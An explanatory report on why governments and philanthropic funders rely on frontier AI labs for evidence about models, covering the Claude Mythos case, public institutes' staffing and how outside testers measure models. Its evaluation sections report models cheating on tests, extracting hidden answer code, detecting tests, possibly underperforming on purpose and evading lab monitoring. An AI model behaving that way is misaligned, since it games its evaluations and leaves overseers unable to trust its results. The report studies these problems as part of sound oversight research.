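# Why governments and philanthropic funders depend on frontier AI labs for information, and what this does to policy evidence

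## What governments and funders need to know about AI and who knows it

Governments write rules for artificial intelligence, buy it and defend against its misuse, and foundations pay for research on its risks. Both need to know what AI systems can do, and much of what they know comes from the companies that build them. Regulators in some other fields depend less on companies for information. American road-safety officials crash-test cars with dummies inside and share the data with the public, as ABC News noted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By contrast, an official who wants to test an unreleased AI model usually needs the maker's consent.

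The most important AI makers are the frontier labs, companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. A lab normally uses a new model internally before selling it, which is called internal deployment. When it releases the model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards.

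Three public bodies matter here. CAISI is the US Commerce Department's testing centre. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, as FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from 2023 and tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it has statutory authority, while CAISI and AISI rely on agreements.

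Among private funders, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025) is the largest backer of work on AI risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Schmidt Sciences is the research charity of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. Grants like theirs help determine which think tanks, university groups and third-party evaluators exist. Third-party evaluators, such as METR, are organisations outside labs and government that test models or review labs' safety claims. Funders have less power over labs than governments do, but they rely on the same policy evidence, meaning the test results, facts, forecasts and testimony that people use to make decisions about AI.

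### Four questions, and who can see the answers

Officials and grant-makers mostly want to know what a model can do, how fast capabilities are growing, whether safeguards hold, and what goes wrong when people use the model.

The lab learns what a model can do before anyone else, through evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities, its behaviour or how well its safeguards hold. A low score is ambiguous because the model might have managed the task with better prompts, more attempts, extra tools or further training. Drawing out its full ability (elicitation) takes skill and computing power. Outsiders can do this work too if the lab grants them pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test the model before its public release. After release, anyone with an account can try, but only on the product with its safeguards switched on. In May 2026 CAISI said that developers frequently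 give it versions with those safeguards reduced or removed.

Growth in AI capabilities is easier to follow from outside the labs, because testers can run the same tasks on each new model. AISI has done this for hacking skills since 2023. In November 2025 it estimated that these skills were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, and according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, two models then exceeded that pace. Outsiders cannot measure the next model, which a lab may already be running internally, and they rarely know why the rate of growth changes.

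Outsiders can more easily prove that a safeguard fails than that it works. They can test a public product without anyone's permission, and breaking the safeguard proves that it fails. They learn little if they try and can't break it. Only the lab knows how the safeguard works and how often it triggers.

When people are harmed by an AI system in use, customers and victims know about their own incidents, while the lab holds the logs that might show how common such incidents are. When a lab deploys a system only internally, there are no outside customers, so often only the lab sees any harm that occurs.

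### One finding, from training to an executive order

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at breaking into computers, is a good case to follow because it eventually led to a presidential decision.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports signs of very strong general ability early in training. The company held a 24-hour internal review, opened the model to its staff on 24 February, and announced it on 7 April. During those six weeks, only Anthropic and the testers it had picked could measure the model's abilities.

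Anthropic's own tests nearly failed to show how much the model's hacking ability had grown, because they were too easy for it. On Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, it solved all 35 puzzles the company ran in every one of ten trials, so the test could not measure how much further its ability went. CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce 1,507 known weaknesses in real software, left a little more room to measure improvement, with the model scoring 83 per cent against 67 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The alarming evidence, which a lab running only the puzzles would have missed, came when staff had the model examine real operating systems and browsers, where it found unknown flaws and built working attacks on them.

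Outside testers came next, and their results depended on which model they had. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level puzzles. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It got stuck on Cooling Tower, a second simulation that imitates an industrial site. The institute warned that its test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say how the model would do against a well-defended target.

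A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, attributes the Cooling Tower result to the version that Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April. If that is right, AISI's first published figures described a weaker model than the one partners already had. Epoch AI thinks the same confusion between versions explains why some sceptics saw little difference between Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since the early version was close to GPT-5.5.

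Epoch AI's review, published on 11 June, also assessed two parts of Anthropic's launch claim separately. The model was about seven months ahead of trend at writing attacks (with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months). Its advance in finding flaws was much less clear, because Anthropic's partner programme included up to $100 million in credits, and more searching turns up more bugs whichever model is used.

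Officials acted before AISI had published its findings. On 7 April, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks to warn them, Bloomberg reported in *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The two may have had private information, but the public case for concern that day was largely Anthropic's own. By early May, the White House was considering formal government vetting of new models, and officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

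The AI order that President Trump signed on 2 June was mild. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the order to Mythos and compares it with a leaked draft. The draft gave the government 90 days of early access to the strongest models, while the signed version gives it up to 30. CSIS thinks the cut was probably a compromise between security officials and people in the administration more sympathetic to the industry. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the access voluntary and rules out reading the section as authority for compulsory licensing. It also sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, so the public may never see some of the evidence. The European Commission confirmed an agreement for access to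 Mythos only on 1 June, nearly eight weeks after the launch, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

### Private facts, skill and permission

Outsiders in that story lacked different things at different points, and no single remedy would have supplied them all.

Some of the information governments and funders lacked was private to the labs. Anthropic combines scores from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into one ability score per model and plots the scores over time. It then divides the recent slope of the line by the earlier slope. With Mythos, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analysts put the break between the two periods. A steeper slope could mean that AI had begun to speed up AI research, but it could also have other causes. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic concluded that human research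 explained the gains it could identify. It admitted that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly" because the details were sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more information. Testing the finished model cannot settle the question, because the answer depends on who had which idea and when.

When governments lack facts about AI, the remedy is for labs to disclose them, preferably with someone able to check what they disclose. Mulani and Whittlestone made this case in 2023 in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, just as Britain won promises of early access to models from three labs. They wanted labs to report test results and computing power to the government, ideally a month before training and again a month before release. They argued that officials would need these reports even if they had access to the models, because the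 reports would cover tests that officials could not yet run and facts that nobody can learn by using a model, and some would arrive before training had finished. They also warned that if officials can use a bad result against a lab, the lab has a reason not to run the test.

Governments and funders also depend on labs for skill, when anyone with the model could obtain the information but only the lab's staff know how. Disclosure rules do little about this. The remedy is public evaluation capacity, which is mainly the staff and computing power, but also the tests, access and legal authority, that a public body needs to measure AI for itself.

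Governments also need permission to test models. A government institute can have good testers and a finished set of tests and still be waiting for a model, as the Commission waited for Mythos. A contract secures access for as long as the lab wants to keep the contract, and a law can secure it for longer. The terms of access matter as much as whether the lab grants it, because a tester with only a few days and an early version of the model may measure the wrong thing, even if the measurements are accurate.

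Governments and funders can easily spend money on the wrong remedy. A legal right to test models is of little use without staff to run the tests, and testers who lack access will spend their time on models that the labs have already moved past. Compulsory reports are also of limited use if nobody in government can tell a good evaluation from a poor one.

### The case for governments measuring AI themselves

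The best-known early argument for public measurement of AI is mainly about skill. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) observed that governments use inflation figures to steer economies and traffic counts to plan roads, but had nothing comparable for AI. Governments relied instead on occasional meetings of experts, which were too slow. Whittlestone and Clark wanted them to continuously track research, test products on the market and monitor the harm those products did.

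They said contractors could do much of this work, but governments should set the aims and keep the core data and tools. Work done inside government would fit the decisions officials face, train public servants who could then advise other departments, and produce tools that could be reused. It would also reduce reliance on third parties. Their model was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency that now houses CAISI. In 2019, NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

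They predicted three things if governments did nothing. Companies would release harmful systems that governments had no tools to deal with. The gap between what companies knew and what governments could see or check would widen, so releases would surprise officials and lead to hurried lawmaking. And private money would fund the measurement that governments neglected, in ways that suited commercial interests. Spring 2026 looks a good deal like the second prediction, with an urgent meeting of bankers and an order within two months. But one episode can't prove the forecast, and the order mostly asks for voluntary participation, which is not what they meant by bad law.

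Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was there when the paper appeared and now leads the Anthropic Institute as the company's Head of Public Benefit. This affiliation gives no obvious reason to favour the paper's argument, since a government that does its own measuring needs labs less. But it is relevant to a footnote in which Clark and Whittlestone declined to ask for privileged access to company information and limited governments to what an ordinary customer could get. Facial recognition systems were on sale, so the limit did not affect their main example. Mythos Preview was never on general sale, so a government keeping to the footnote could not have tested it. In a 2023 proposal, Whittlestone and Mulani dropped the limit and asked labs for internal results.

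### What nobody knows yet

Some answers would be missing even if labs opened every file. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) keep gaps in scientific understanding apart from information asymmetries. (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the outside reviewers; the writers had full control of the text.)

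The scientific gaps affect labs too. Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, or trace why it gave a particular answer. Tests before release often predict behaviour in use poorly, which Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. In one study they cite, tuning models to sound warm raised their rate of errors, such as unsafe medical advice, by 10 to 30 percentage points, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Forcing a lab to publish its results would not close these gaps, because the results are unreliable. Closing them takes research, which funders can pay for, though some of it requires access from a lab.

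The information asymmetries concern facts that labs already know: what data they trained on, what safety problems they encountered and how the model performed on internal tests. Labs also have systems more capable than the public ones. Bengio and colleagues accept that there are fair reasons to withhold some of this information, including security and trade secrets, but add that secrecy can also hide bad practices, such as using unlicensed data.

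Both kinds of gap contribute to the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may act badly if they act early but may leave people exposed if they wait for proof. How much proof to require is also disputed. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the labs have the missing information or nobody does. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos fell short of its threshold for automating AI research, but was less confident in this judgment than for any earlier model. The main reason it gave was that staff had used the model every day and it did not seem close to replacing them. An official reading this cannot tell how much of the uncertainty the company's records would resolve and how much Anthropic shares.

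## Where the skilled people and the computing power are

An official who obtained all of Anthropic's records on Mythos would still need someone who could evaluate them. People learn this skill mostly by working on very large models, and companies build nearly all of those models.

### How concentration feeds itself

Training a frontier model takes vast numbers of specialised processors, mostly GPUs, which a company has to pay for before the model earns anything. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes the resulting cumulative advantage. A company with more computing power can train better models, which bring in customers, and the revenue pays for the next generation. Researchers who want to study how large models behave need to run large experiments, so they tend to go where that is possible. Their work improves the models, and the company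 earns more, which lets it buy more processors and offer higher salaries.

According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, AI companies' revenue is rising at historically fast rates while their spending on computing reaches new records. Google alone reported more than $150 billion of capital spending in 2025. Investors' money also lets labs spend before they earn revenue. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) puts private investment in AI at $344.7 billion in 2025, more than twice the 2024 figure.

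There is less evidence that computing power attracts the researchers. In *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, a paper for the Computing Research Association, Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) say that top researchers increasingly go to a small group of large companies. But those companies also pay far more than universities do, and the paper's figures cannot separate the effect of pay from that of computing power.

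The loop also applies more to frontier models than to AI in general. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). So an organisation with modest means can sometimes match a large model. But officials usually ask about the newest models, and by the time outsiders have matched one, its maker has probably moved on to a newer one.

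### Learning to test a frontier model

Almost anyone can run a benchmark, but elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, is harder. IFP, a Washington think tank, described the work in spring 2026. A model's score increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps, so testers must try many set-ups. They must then read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, since they can't tell from the score alone whether it passed by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

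Testing models is partly a craft, and lab staff get more practice at it. They use each model earlier than outsiders do, can compare versions as training proceeds, and can ask the colleague who trained the model when a result looks odd. Outsiders often can't see how a model was trained. Stanford HAI counts 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 whose makers did not release the training code. Regulators need this knowledge as well as testers. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, said in Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that to put rules in the right places, "you need people who understand the ins-and-outs of model training and deployment."

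Still, people can learn a good deal of this outside a lab. They can practise on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and try to break the safeguards on public products. They can now also learn at AISI, where the red team, which attacks models' safeguards to find weaknesses, has published new methods of attack, and staff work on unreleased models when the labs agree.

### What the counts of models and processors show

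The usual evidence for industry's dominance is a count of notable models that Stanford HAI takes from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's researchers choose the models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for drawing many citations. In the version of 12 February 2026, the list had 95 models for 2025, of which 87 came from industry. The other eight were five collaborations between industry and academia, two models from other kinds of organisation, and a single one from academia alone. The year before, academia had none, according to Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*

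The list is selective, and its criteria probably favor whoever spends most, since state-of-the-art results tend to be expensive. Citations also take time to build up, so Epoch AI may yet add some university models from 2025. More importantly, "industry" covers much more than the frontier labs. OpenAI had 19 models on the list, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7, and the rest include models from companies such as LG and Ant Group. The count is strong evidence that universities no longer build leading models by themselves, but weaker evidence that a handful of labs build all of them.

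How much computing power universities have is less certain, because nobody keeps a full record. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions, most of them PhD students. Respondents could typically use four GPUs for a few days at a time. About 85 per cent had no budget for renting cloud computing, and one in ten had access to the H100, then Nvidia's newest data-centre chip. Most wanted to run experiments that needed more computing power than they had, which is some evidence that computing power itself attracts researchers. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so people frustrated with their computing resources may have been more likely to reply.

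In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a different method and also found that the median paper used four GPUs. They had a language model extract details from 5,889 conference papers, published between 2022 and 2024, on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT and Llama. They also surveyed 229 first authors as a check. The number of GPUs differed little between universities and companies, but companies dominated the upper end of total processing speed.

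These data have large gaps. Only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs used, and where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's own account, 46 per cent of authors had used more than they had reported in the paper. A study of published papers will also miss most of what frontier labs do, since the labs have stopped reporting how much computing goes into their leading models.

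University hardware is improving, but slowly compared with the frontier. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined papers on language processing, including some from companies, and found that the median reported capacity rose nearly 14-fold, from about 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. Allen and Taufer say that the computing used to train notable models doubles about every five months, which would be roughly a 4,000-fold increase over five years. The comparison is rough because the first figure measures machine speed and the second measures total calculation, but longer training runs are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

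Testing a model takes much less computing than training one. When IFP estimated the cost of a fully equipped CAISI, it set computing at 8 per cent of the cost of staff and overheads. If that is about right, hiring skilled people is the larger expense for public evaluators, and a shortage of processors affects their work mainly by determining where those people learn the skill.

### New PhDs are going back to universities

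For about a decade, companies took a growing share of new AI PhDs. In its Taulbee Survey, the Computing Research Association tracks where graduates of computing departments in the United States and Canada go. Taufer and colleagues report that 41 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2011 and 71 per cent in 2022. Stanford HAI uses the same survey but puts the 2022 figure at 77 per cent, probably because it leaves graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other position out of the total.

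By 2024, industry's share of new PhDs had fallen from 77 to 65 per cent (or to 63 per cent with everyone included). Companies were hiring about as many as before, 288 in 2024 against 280 in 2022, while the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145. Of the 80 extra graduates, 66 went into academia, eight into industry and six into government. Stanford HAI says that academia took all of the growth, which is a slight overstatement, and that this challenges the story of a brain drain.

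The finding refutes the claim that labs are draining universities of young researchers at an ever faster rate. It is weaker evidence against the argument about who can test frontier models. The survey records only first jobs, so it misses professors and experienced engineers who leave later. It also groups all companies together, so it cannot show how many graduates joined OpenAI rather than a bank. Graduates who stay in academia are also limited to academic computing power. The change does give public institutes a larger pool of trained people outside the companies, but few of them have gone into public service so far. Governments in the two countries hired nine new AI PhDs in 2024, up from three in 2022.

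### Three public bodies and what they can offer

CAISI, AISI and the AI Office all recruit from this small population, on quite different terms. In the table below, CAISI's budget comes from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, and AISI's from a newspaper column in Mint. The AI Office's budget comes from Transformer, which does not make clear whether the figure is annual. AISI's staff numbers are also from Transformer and are now more than a year old. The AI Office's staff numbers come from a Commission answer to the European Parliament, as reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Both pay ranges come from job advertisements, CAISI's from NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) and AISI's from its own *Misuse Red Team*. The British nationality rules are on AISI's *Careers*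 page.

| | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10m (fiscal 2026), plus part of a $10m loan spread over fiscal 2025–26 | About £66m a year (September 2026) | €46.5m, possibly not annual (autumn 2025) |
| Total staff | – | About 250 (August 2025) | More than 140 (June 2026) |
| Technical staff | – | About 90 (August 2025) | Most of the 40 or more people in the safety unit (June 2026) |
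| Advertised pay | $121,785–$197,200 (February 2026) | £65,000–£145,000 for technical roles (September 2026) | $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed (autumn 2025) |
| Nationality | US citizens (February 2026) | Almost any for technical roles, civil service rules for others (November 2026) | EU citizens (autumn 2025) |

Neither FedScoop nor IFP gives a headcount for CAISI, hence the dashes.

AISI's top salary is about $196,000 at the exchange rate Transformer used, almost exactly what CAISI advertises. But AISI's budget is nearly nine times CAISI's annual appropriation, so Britain can afford to hire many more people than the United States at similar advertised pay.

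None of the three pays close to what the frontier labs pay. Transformer reports that technical staff at the labs can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, and that a few have had packages worth hundreds of millions. A million dollars is five times the top of CAISI's pay range. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the ceiling on federal pay at around $250,000, a fraction of what companies offer even to people in the middle of the AI talent market. Public bodies therefore have to attract people with something other than money. In its job advertisement, AISI offers influence on government decisions, early access to models and freedom from product deadlines.

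### Why Britain hired faster than the EU

The AI Office pays well compared with most European employers, but the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more to a scarce specialist. Hiring takes months, and candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Recruits must be EU citizens, and András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that there is also an unwritten political wish for a spread of nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface added that few Europeans have the skills, and that many who have them move to America or prefer London or Paris to Brussels.

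The effects were visible in autumn 2025, when the AI Office had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. The office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. The following June, the Commission still put the total at more than 140. A month later, when the office was about to gain the power to demand access to models and fine labs, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models.

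AISI avoided most of these obstacles. It began with £100 million, it could hire foreigners for technical work, and its set-up spared it much of the usual civil service procedure. It also gets around the pay scale with a "technical allowance", which adds £70,395 to the £74,605 base salary at the top grade in its September 2026 advertisement. Without the allowance, AISI's best-paid researchers would earn less than the top of the AI Office's range. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

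AISI's work may also be more attractive than the AI Office's. Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute (which gives money to Transformer's publisher), pointed out that many people at AISI can concentrate on advanced models and are not part of a regulator. The AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities under the AI Act. Its lawyers and policy staff cannot do the research, and its researchers also have to help apply the law. This comparison covers only two institutions and relies mostly on interviews, so it cannot show how much each cause contributed. The nationality rules probably mattered a good deal, since they exclude people before any discussion of pay.

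The AI Office's safety unit has nevertheless recruited Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. AISI has trouble both attracting people and keeping them, or at least keeping its leaders. By November 2026, its careers page listed Geoffrey Irving as former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as former research director.

### Recruitment in Washington

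In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), told the House science committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources." According to FedScoop, he said it is hard to recruit anyone into government, and harder still to recruit testing experts, who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could attract talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years of public service in the middle of a career spent elsewhere.

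In 2026, NIST advertised for security researchers at CAISI, using a special authority to hire directly because of a "severe shortage of candidates". The appointment can last up to four years without a new competition. It may start with a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies that keeping the person advances the public interest. Recruits would have to accept that uncertainty along with a large pay cut. The government also fired technology workers in 2025, and PYMNTS reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked at a hearing how it could now recruit technologists who were nervous about working for it.

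The citizenship requirement in NIST's advertisement for a research scientist excludes a large part of the field. Stanford HAI reports that 55 per cent of people who completed PhDs in AI software subjects at American universities in 2024 were not US residents. CAISI has other ways to bring people in, including the guest researcher arrangements described in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, and these may reach some of the people it cannot employ.

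### Hiring from the labs

Public bodies that need people with this experience often hire them from the companies they test. Irving came to AISI from DeepMind. Jade Leung, another of its early recruits, had worked at OpenAI and by autumn 2025 was advising the prime minister on AI. AISI tells applicants that their colleagues will include former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

Governments have strong reasons to hire such people. They know which methods raise a model's score, how a lab builds its safeguards and what records it keeps, so they are more likely to notice when a lab's explanation does not make sense. A government that refused to employ them would have to develop the same knowledge slowly from outside, while the models changed every few months. In the meantime its tests would probably be weaker, which would also be convenient for labs.

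Former lab employees may, however, own shares in their old employer. NIST requires CAISI's recruits to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after that, which should reveal any shares but will not reveal friendships or hopes of a future job. Those hopes are a bigger problem with tours of duty, because the recruits are supposed to leave, and the obvious next employer for someone who tests frontier models is a frontier lab. This gives testers a reason to be lenient. But labs also hire people for their skill in finding faults, so a tester who later seeks a lab job may gain more from a reputation for toughness.

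Shared assumptions are harder to guard against because people can hold them in good faith. Someone who learned to evaluate models at a lab may keep its ideas about which risks are worth testing for and how much testing is enough. If nobody at the lab thought to measure something, a former employee may not think of it either.

Recruiting from universities reduces these ties but does not remove them. Of the papers on foundation models whose type of funder Hao and colleagues could identify, 29 per cent had corporate funding, though only about 15 per cent of all the papers gave such details. Marciniak warns that free cloud credits can steer academics towards topics that suit the provider.

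Transformer lists moves between labs and government. These are evidence of close contact, but none shows that an official changed a finding to please a lab. A public body can lower the risk of that happening by putting former lab staff in teams with people who learned the work elsewhere. More of these people are available now because more new PhDs are choosing academia than in 2022.

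## What outside testers need from a lab to measure a model

Even skilled outside testers can measure only what a lab lets them use. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into how far testers can reach into the model, what the lab tells them about it, and how long they have. It finds that outsiders often get shallow access, information they can't check, and days rather than weeks to test.

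### From the public product to the lab's own records

A tester with an ordinary account can study the product that customers use and look for ways around its safeguards. But an account is a poor tool for measuring ability, because a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that can't do it. Usage limits may also prevent the tester from making enough attempts to get a reliable success rate.

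Labs can remove a model's safeguards in two stages. The first turns off the system-level safeguards, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The second also removes the model-level safeguards, which are the refusals the model learned in training, and leaves a "helpful-only" version. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares a Chinese model with American ones, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the filters off but the trained refusals in place. Testing either version shows more of what a model can do but doesn't measure how well the safeguards protect the public, so CAISI ran its safeguard tests separately, on models set up as customers get them.

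Current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but labs often hide the raw text from customers. A tester who can read it has a better chance of telling why a model failed. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning, which found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Reasoning text is weaker evidence if the lab has penalised the model for what it writes there, since the model may then learn to leave its intentions out. Outsiders have to ask the lab whether it has done that. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" from METR made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, but METR was relying on OpenAI's own account.

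A lab can go further and let testers train the model on their own data. This can bring out abilities that prompts miss, and it imitates what customers could do if the lab sells further training as a service. But if a tester trains a model on a thousand solved hacking puzzles and it then solves a new one, the tester may have taught it the skill rather than uncovered it. Charnock and colleagues put training the model at the same level of access as seeing the probability it gives each possible next word. These probabilities save a lot of work on short questions, because the tester can read off how likely the right answer is instead of asking the same question hundreds of times.

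A tester with a model's weights, or trained parameters, can examine and alter its inner workings. This access can help detect deliberate underperformance. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) explains that adding random noise to a model steadily lowers its score if it was performing at its true level, but can raise its score if it was holding back. The method works less well on tasks that need deeper processing, where the noise may destroy the ability before revealing it. Labs have reason to fear that someone with this much access could copy the model. Charnock and colleagues think testers could instead work on the lab's premises, or through an interface that keeps the weights on the lab's servers.

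A tester needs internal logs and time with a lab's staff to learn how the lab trained a model and what happened when staff used it, because the weights do not show this. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) worried that later models might show less bad behaviour only because they had become better at evading the lab's monitoring. It called this "impossible to validate" through ordinary testing before release, because the evidence is in the lab's internal systems. But most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes graded levels of assurance for audits.

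### Why a failed test proves little

However much access testers have, a test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails might have succeeded with better elicitation. When CAISI ran its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2, it used a few lines of prompt from Z.ai, the developer, that told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without them, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

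The software around the model can matter more. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) compares ways of running an AI agent on long hacking tasks. Under a set-up called ReSum, agents repeatedly tried to stop early in 97 per cent of runs, and in 86 per cent they wrote at least one summary that judged the task impossible. With the same DeepSeek model and a different set-up, agents kept making progress late in the run. They finished with better average results at a lower average cost, so a tester who had tried only ReSum would have underestimated the model.

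Computing budgets also limit what testers can measure. On hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds five points, for example, a gain of 20 points takes 16 times as many tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. A tester with a fixed budget will therefore cut off the hardest tasks first, which are usually the ones officials care about.

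More computing doesn't always help. AISI found that it helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and that on a medical benchmark every model's performance levelled off within the standard budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a similar result on hacking tasks, where nearly all the successes came within 2.5 million tokens and allowing 5 million added almost nothing. But testers can only find where performance levels off by paying for runs that go beyond that point.

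Chance also limits what a tester can conclude from a model's failures. Suppose a model fails all 60 attempts at a task. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.05, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate is below roughly 5 per cent. If the rate really is 5 per cent and a user makes 50 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 92 per cent.

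The same calculation for other numbers of attempts shows how quickly a small test loses its value:

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate the result allows (95% confidence) | Chance that a user at that rate succeeds at least once in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 60 | 5% | 92% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

These are worst cases, and the true rate may well be zero. The calculations also assume that attempts are independent, but a model that lacks some necessary fact will probably fail all 50 times. The user also has to recognise a success, which is easy with a working attack on a computer and harder with medical advice. But the bound accounts only for chance in the test results, and a user with better prompts or more computing power than the tester may have a higher success rate on every attempt.

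Realistic tests can be too expensive and slow for a tester with a small budget and a few days. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which cost about $1,000. They put the cost of an Anthropic experiment, in which agents wrote a C compiler, at about $20,000. At that rate, sixty attempts would cost $1.2 million. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that failed. Longer testing periods also have a drawback, because the lab may change the model before releasing it.

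Kapoor and colleagues offer a partial solution. They argue that measuring average performance requires large samples, but an early warning needs only the best case, which a few long runs can show if people help the agent past incidental obstacles such as login checks. Their app agent needed one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. One success like this shows that an agent can do a task, but not that it can do so reliably. A hurried tester can therefore raise an alarm far more easily than give reassurance, which is usually what the lab and the government want before a release.

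### High scores that mislead

High scores can also mislead. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is an estimate of the length of task that a model completes half the time. It is based on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same set-up, and in one task it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

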